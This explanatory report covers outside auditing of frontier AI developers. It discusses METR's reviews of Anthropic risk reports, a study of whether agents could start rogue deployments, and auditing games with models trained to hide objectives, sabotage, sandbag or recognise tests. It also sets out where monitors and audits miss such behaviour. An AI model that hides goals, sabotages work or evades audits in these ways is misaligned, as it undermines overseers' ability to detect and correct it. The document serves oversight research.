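Developers tend to describe a more limited role for outside testers. In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it. Outsiders might confirm the company's results, for example by repeating a test in which a model scored just below a danger threshold. This can expose scoring mistakes or show that a small change to the instructions changes the result. They might also use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, to look for risks the company missed. Or they might provide expertise the company lacks, particularly in classified subjects.

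METR's test of Sol was mostly an independent check using METR's own methods. The Forum acknowledges that results from different assessors are hard to compare because technical standards are lacking. It also recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" to protect trade secrets and security. This is sensible for testing a single ability, but it conflicts with METR's view that outsiders need deep access to find out whether a model has learned to hide its behaviour.

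The Forum also says developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 when only selected American organisations could use it, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that it did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A group without early access can sometimes test a model after release, as METR has done with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but by then the public is already using it.

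## Reviews of a company's own safety argument

A pre-release test shows what a model did during the test. Outsiders need information from inside the company to learn how the developer trained the model or what the developer's staff have seen it do. They can get some of this information by reviewing a risk report, which is the developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose and why. The reviewer reads the argument, asks for the private evidence behind it and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The reviewer may not run any new tests on the model. Since October 2025, METR has published five such reviews of Anthropic.

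### How a risk report makes its case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model is one that acts on aims its developer didn't intend.

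Anthropic's safety argument on misalignment has eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others are that severe, unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in one of the ways Anthropic considers more plausible. Because the claims are numbered, a critic can reject one and see how much the argument then depends on the others.

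It also shows where the argument depends on combining evidence. Anthropic calls unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", but each of the four grounds it gives supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak grounds can together support a stronger conclusion if they don't share a weakness. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and a test that would catch the flaw half the time finds nothing. If the test never gives false alarms, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. A second, independent test of the same quality that also finds nothing would lower it to about 6%. But if both tests miss the same flaws, perhaps because the model recognises both as tests, the chance stays at 11%.

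A reviewer can check a lot without running the model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked of each major claim whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. It graded each problem as minor, significant or critical, where a critical problem was one likely to change the main conclusion.

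For example, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, citing how easily people could jailbreak it (trick it into ignoring its rules). METR objected that this is very weak evidence of low ability, but graded it as a minor issue, one very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.

### Five reviews of Anthropic

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Limits on publication | Verdict |
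|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, an internal review, test samples, answers from staff | METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist | Agreed that the risk was low |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, an internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Anthropic cut five passages from its public report | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; found several supporting claims weak |
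| 8 May 2026 | Automated R&D by Opus 4.6 or a weaker model | The report and other private material | METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold that material | Found the argument inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion on other evidence |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, from the August 2026 report | The internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
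| 5 November 2026 | Automated R&D, from the August 2026 report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose that it had | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have passed an early warning threshold |

The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote as practice for reports that the company's own safety policy might later require. They considered nine ways a model could use sabotage to set up a later catastrophe, such as corrupting the data used to train its successors.

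METR first sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its verdict would depend on, then followed up on some of the answers, partly in calls with staff. For instance, it asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that Anthropic had noticed in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. An outsider who had read only the finished report would hardly have known to ask about the persona.

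METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might be reasoning towards bad ends "instinctually", in a way the evaluations would not have made obvious. It thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. A draft of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed 3 significant problems and 9 minor ones.

A company that can correct its report before anyone else sees it may produce a better report, but readers may not learn how weak the original argument was. For this reason, METR published reviews of both the original report and a revised version in March and May 2026, and told readers to rely on the review of the original.

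In March, METR doubted that Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 for misalignment were sensitive enough. The model might have recognised them as tests, and they had missed some mild misbehaviour that METR knew about, so METR suspected they had missed more. METR also said it was more confident in its verdict because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't exist yet when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

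The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey about use of the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating R&D. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and its own earlier research had found that people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

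METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It agreed in the end because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. A reader who knew only that METR agreed would therefore know very little about the quality of Anthropic's argument.

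The October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They attributed the low risk less to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

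This reassurance is much weaker than it may sound. If a model is safe because it is well behaved, a more capable successor trained in the same way might be safe too, but the argument that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous stops holding as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic redacted from the public version of its report, and these led them to think the company's internal monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

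METR has agreed in all five reviews that the risk was low. Anthropic could have blocked the October review but, to its credit, let serious criticism through. But nobody has yet seen what a company with a veto would do if the reviewer found the risk unacceptable, when the pressure to suppress the review would be far greater.

### A review of four companies at once

A risk report covers the models and dangers that its author chooses. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead began with its own question. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

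Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought. Each also shared private information about the model's abilities, how staff used and supervised AI, and how fast its AI was improving. METR also used system cards and other published work. It wrote a private report for each company, asked which private facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

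METR asked whether the agents had the means and motive to start a rogue deployment, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026 agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months as the agents became more capable.

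This finding is about what could have happened, and METR did not report that any agent had started such a deployment. The finding also applies to the companies as a group. METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between them, so readers can't use the report to tell which company has better safeguards.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response to their comments. At the top of the report, METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. But METR itself decided what counted as important, and it admits that companies removed some interesting details without any note in the text.

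Any company could also leave without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. Readers know that four companies took part, but they would not know if a fifth had dropped out, perhaps because it disliked what METR was finding. METR says it offered these terms because it needs good relationships with the companies, and that this need affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question. METR stands by its conclusions but says the project "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

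### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR got much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build the next, the company's abilities could grow faster than outsiders can assess them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR saw scores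 for unreleased models but did not ask to try them and did not have the chance to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. They guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

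Most of the public evidence is a benchmark trend. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, and it was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

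METR also polled employees informally, and they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason, since programmers in its own trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Even if the employees were right, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait days for a training run.

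The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic wrote in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, and nobody could have found the problem with it by testing a model.

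METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not one of the investigators, went further in a comment on the main assessment, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

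### What a reader can check

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for a future model, and details of what might slow the research down.

Readers can still check and criticize the benchmark analysis, and the wide range of results under different assumptions shows how uncertain it is. But the scores for unreleased models came from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can rerun the tests. The public evidence alone is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Readers depend heavily on METR's judgment for the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had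 several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different view from the same documents.

Trusting METR's honesty is therefore not enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust an evaluator's judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, readers can tell which ones are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one. Published evidence also lets other developers copy safety methods that work.

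Cotra also questions whether "verification" is the right goal yet. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, so outsiders would do more good by producing new evidence than by evaluating a company's argument. METR's assessment of Anthropic produced new evidence, but most of the best evidence stayed private.

Anthropic says the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This justification is plausible, and someone worried about the speed of AI progress might support it, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep its lead. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

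In October 2025, Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions in its risk report, including whether they were fairly balanced against the public interest and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR approved them and persuaded Anthropic to describe one important omission. In the November assessment, METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. That would let someone other than METR and Anthropic weigh the evidence without giving it to competitors, although members would need expert help to understand it.

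### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more permanent arrangement in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others.

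Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it cannot veto their publication of a risk analysis. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

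Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. It wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

An embedded evaluator could fix an important weakness of the earlier reviews. Someone who reads a risk report sees only what the company chose to include, and may not know what to ask about the rest. An embedded team can come across an awkward test result or a worried engineer it didn't know to ask about. Whether it does depends on how freely it can look around. A company that loses its veto may also still have the right to redact.

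### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter essay published in September, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

The first objection concerns conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works alongside some of them in a shared research centre. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR might have to withdraw if it followed the same rules. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the November assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague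 without a conflict review that person's work.

Even without corruption, evaluators who share an office, friends and career prospects with the people they assess may come to share their assumptions about which risks are normal. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but banking also shows the danger of this cultural capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks.

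METR's published record partly answers doubts about its independence. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and in October it criticised another one even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR also depends less on developers' money than most auditors do on their clients', and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Shared social circles are harder to avoid, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them have worked at the companies. Stricter rules would make METR more independent but might leave it with fewer people who could recognise a bad argument.

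Gyges has a strong case on staffing. METR investigated one question in eleven weeks with two and a half people, but a team that size can't watch a whole company. Six people with permanent access could do more, though they would still have to limit themselves to a few questions.

The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could end it. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests during the November assessment. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division, so readers know only that the check was not done. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

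METR can publish its criticism or publicly refuse to continue, which might embarrass a company that has promised openness. That gives it some influence, but less than a regulator has. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". It has since gained far more access, but no legal power over the companies.

### The staff who talk to evaluators

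Outsiders also depend on employees willing to speak openly. Maurice Chiodo's advice that auditors need people more than documents assumes those people won't suffer for helping. In October 2026, that assumption became the subject of a public dispute at OpenAI.

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported the company's and the researchers' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with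 METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public statements don't settle who was right. A company may have a good reason to punish someone who mishandles secrets, even if the person receiving them is an evaluator. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to volunteer information. The company could reduce this problem for an embedded evaluator by putting in writing what staff may tell evaluators and who resolves disagreements. The evaluator could also ask about retaliation directly, much as METR asked Anthropic about whistleblowing in 2025.

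### Protecting the secrets

Security is a legitimate reason for companies to limit access. Every organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves, and evaluators are much smaller than the companies they assess. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

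Evaluators can work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does, so that the files need not leave the company. Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" access applies the same idea to a model's weights. But a company that controls the equipment may be able to see which files its evaluators open and what they search for. Evaluators may also be unable to keep records to consult after losing access. An agreement could address both problems by limiting what the company may log and providing for a sealed copy of the evidence.

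A second team could then examine the same evidence and report whether it agreed, without publishing any secrets. This team would be checking METR's interpretation of documents, which leaves more room for honest disagreement than the pollution readings that engineers re-checked in Gujarat. It would need to be independent of METR and the developer, and very few organisations currently have both that independence and the necessary expertise.

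## Experiments that test the auditors

If a second team read METR's evidence and agreed with its conclusions, readers would have more reason to trust those conclusions, but both teams could be making the same mistake. Readers also need to know how often an audit method gives the wrong answer. Doctors know this for many medical tests because researchers have tried them on people whose condition was already confirmed in another way, then counted how many sick people each test missed and how many healthy people it wrongly flagged. A test that misses 40% of cases can still be useful, as long as the doctor knows that a negative result doesn't rule out the disease.

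AI auditors rarely have such figures, because nobody knows for certain which real models have hidden flaws. Researchers get around this with auditing games, where they plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents these games as a way to check whether an audit caught everything. A game can measure false alarms only if it includes models with no planted flaw, and some of the best-known games don't.

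### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the secret aim of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide these beliefs.

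Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three of them found it, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The team that failed was the one with only black-box access, whereas successful auditors could examine the model's weights and training data, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

This result fits the idea that auditors need deep access, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the team with the least access was 1 in 4. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which helped more.

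Better figures are hard to get from human teams, because people who have learned the answer can't play again and there are few experts to replace them. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing, which researchers can rerun as often as they like. One agent found the hidden aim in 13% of its runs. It tended to stick to its early ideas, and when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to its success. The researchers had developed the agent using this same game, so it might do worse on other models.

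The researchers gave a second agent the easier task of writing a test for a behaviour they specified. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty in an audit is working out what to look for.

### AuditBench

The Marks game has only one flawed model, and a method that works on it may fail on others. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four models, using different training methods. They also trained all the models not to confess. Some of the behaviours are easy to notice, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain situations, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

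The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus an attempt to make the model more honest by altering its activations | 22.3% |
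| Chat, plus summaries of tests by Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gives the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual assistant role, in which it has learned to keep its secret. For each tool, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts and collected the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have given the model raw text to continue, it never did.

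For example, the model that favoured Anthropic researchers seldom showed this bias in chat. When the helper had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model. None of the tools for reading internals helped with this behaviour. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, one of those tools raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two of the prompting helpers raised it to 15.

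The agent's success rate varied widely with the training method. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor has no way to know which group a new frontier model resembles.

AuditBench measures only how often the agent finds a flaw that is there. Every model in the benchmark has one, so an agent isn't penalized for suspecting every model. Allowing the agent ten guesses is also generous, since a real auditor who gave a company ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, might not be taken seriously. But the scoring may sometimes be unfair to the agent, because it gave no credit for finding quirks the original model already had.

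### A game with sound models in it

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two without that training. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations and a report on each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

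The researcher judged all five correctly, which someone tossing a coin would do only about 3% of the time. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. The automated report alone exposed only one of the three. The evidence against the other two saboteurs was in the conversations, but it was lost when the agent summarised thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

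The result is encouraging, but this was an easy case because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing or to behave well when they noticed a test. Five models are also too few to give useful error rates.

Even a larger game would give error rates only for the exact set-up it used. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with different background material for the auditing model. They scored reward hacking, which here meant cheating on impossible coding tasks, from 1 to 10. With one pair of auditor and target models, giving the auditor some real code cut the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. With another pair, giving the auditor records of the target's past behaviour raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase appeared even when the auditor got only a short summary of the test those records came from. The target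 models hadn't changed, so a company could get a much better result by choosing a different set-up.

### Does an auditor need to see inside the model?

Good answers to test questions can't prove that a model has no fault. Casper and colleagues think examining a model's internals can provide some evidence that a fault is absent, which is one reason they consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit.

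An auditor who suspects a model of pandering to users' political views, but has only black-box access, can only try many conversations and look for it. White-box access also lets the auditor train a simple program to predict, from the model's activations, whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so is unlikely to be pandering to them. A better program might still find the information, so the failure isn't proof.

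White-box access also allows stronger attacks. Some failures occur only in response to rare inputs that an auditor is unlikely to find. An auditor who can alter the model's activations directly may be able to trigger these failures without finding the inputs. Behaving well under this kind of attack is a harder test for a model than resisting typed prompts. Casper and colleagues add that several of the most effective attacks on closed models were first computed on open models.

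Some researchers want auditors to see training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows what the company has already tested can concentrate on the gaps. To reduce the risk of leaks, auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and have the company run them on the real one.

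*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an auditor needs more than black-box access, and the experimental results are mixed. The Marks game supports Casper and colleagues, but in AuditBench the best tools didn't look inside the model. Public access might still not have been enough, because those tools depend on sending text outside the normal chat format, which companies often don't let customers do. The agent may also have made poor use of the tools that do look inside. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, one of those tools pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert might have used the clue better.

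Goyal and colleagues found that the value of access depends on the task. They trained small programs to act as auditors and varied each program's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the model it could see. More queries and a larger program helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups of people differently. Access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. In the third task, detecting lies told by four large language models, seeing a single internal layer gave most of the benefit. More access didn't always help with kinds of lies that the program hadn't seen in training. The first two tasks used small models built for the experiment, so those results may not hold for frontier models.

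*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's game on deliberate underperformance. The results suggest that auditors cannot yet reliably tell a model that is underperforming on purpose from one that is weak. Retraining the model helped the auditors most, which suggests that auditors should ask for permission to do it.

The experiments suggest that questions alone are a poor way to rule out a flaw that a model has learned to hide. They give less support to the idea that seeing a model's internals will improve an audit by itself. Access to training data and permission to retrain the model look more promising, but the evidence for each comes from very few games, and AuditBench tested neither.

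### What a clean report is worth

The following example is illustrative, and its figures don't come from any real audit. Suppose that 5% of models have a serious hidden flaw. Auditors catch 75% of the flawed models and raise a false alarm on 10% of the sound ones. Out of 2,000 models, 100 are flawed and 1,900 are sound. The auditors miss 25 of the flawed models and correctly clear 1,710 of the sound ones, so 1,735 models get a clean report. The chance that a model with a clean report is flawed is:

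25 ÷ (25 + 1,710) ≈ 1.4%

A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to 1.4%. The table shows the result if the auditors catch only 25% of flawed models and everything else stays the same.

| | Auditors catch 75% | Auditors catch 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models with a clean report | 25 | 75 |
| Sound models with a clean report | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean report | 1.4% | 4.2% |
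| Chance of a flaw after an alarm | 28% | 12% |

A clean report from the weaker audit barely changes the estimated chance that a model is flawed, even though it could be word for word the same as a clean report from the better one. That chance also depends on how common flaws are to begin with. If 30% of models were flawed, a clean report from the better auditors would still leave about an 11% chance of a flaw.

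Most alarms from even the better auditors would be false, because sound models are much more common than flawed ones. An alarm therefore justifies further investigation but is weak grounds for condemning a model.

Real error rates can be much worse than those in the example. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors at one cut-off flagged sabotage in 51% of their reviews of sabotaged research projects and 31% of their reviews of honest ones. At those rates, nearly all alarms would be false if sabotage were rare, and a clean report would lower a 5% chance of sabotage only to about 3.6%.

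Readers of a real audit of a frontier model usually can't do this calculation, because they don't know the auditors' error rates or what share of frontier models have a serious hidden flaw.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

The main weakness of auditing games is that researchers plant the flaws, and a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, which can leave obvious traces. *Diff Mining* examined how such training had shifted the next-word probabilities of the model from the Marks game, and "chocolate" was among the words that stood out. A natural flaw might come from material scattered throughout a model's training and leave no such clue.

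*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes ways to check for these traces in model organisms, which are models with a planted flaw. One check is whether a program can tell the altered model's written reasoning from the original's. Ideally, the program would be right only half the time, no better than guessing.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method, and then tried to detect the quirks with four techniques for reading a model's internals.

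The results varied greatly with the training method. The researchers considered one method the most realistic because it mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training. Quirks planted this way were often harder to find, as were most quirks that a model learned from another model's answers. If the same is true of large models and serious flaws, the success rates in many auditing games are too optimistic, at least for auditors who rely on reading a model's internals.

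Experiments with planted flaws could also underestimate auditors. In their study of underperformance, Taylor and colleagues point out that a flaw deliberately trained into a model may be harder to detect than one that develops by accident. A model that reasons its way into misbehaving may reveal its plan in its written reasoning, while a model trained directly to misbehave may have no plan to write down. A more direct check on an audit method would be to count how many of the models it cleared later showed serious faults in use.

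## What statistics and theory say testing can prove

People must use cleared models for some time before anyone can count how many later fail. Before release, an auditor often has only a series of tests that found no failures. Basic probability limits what those tests can prove, even if the auditor judges every answer correctly.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses. Its chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n passes and no failures, the tester can work out how high p would have to be for a clean run to be an unlikely piece of luck. Statisticians usually set the line at 5%:

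(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model passes all n tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than 3 ÷ n, because a higher rate would produce a run with no failures less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit, not an estimate, since the true rate could be zero.

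After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 uses. If people use the model ten million times a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |
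| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

A rate of 3,000 failures a day might be acceptable if the failures are wrong cooking times, but not if they are usable instructions for a weapon.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many versions of the same question. Suppose 10,000 prompts consist of 100 questions, each reworded 100 times. If the model treats every version of a question alike, the tester has in effect run 100 tests, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

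The tests must also be a random sample of real use. Waymo can count the miles its driverless cars have covered in ordinary traffic, but testers of an unreleased model have to write prompts themselves or reuse ones that people sent to an older model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to use a result from one setting to predict reliability in another.

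The model must also stay the same, and even a repair counts as a change. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again.

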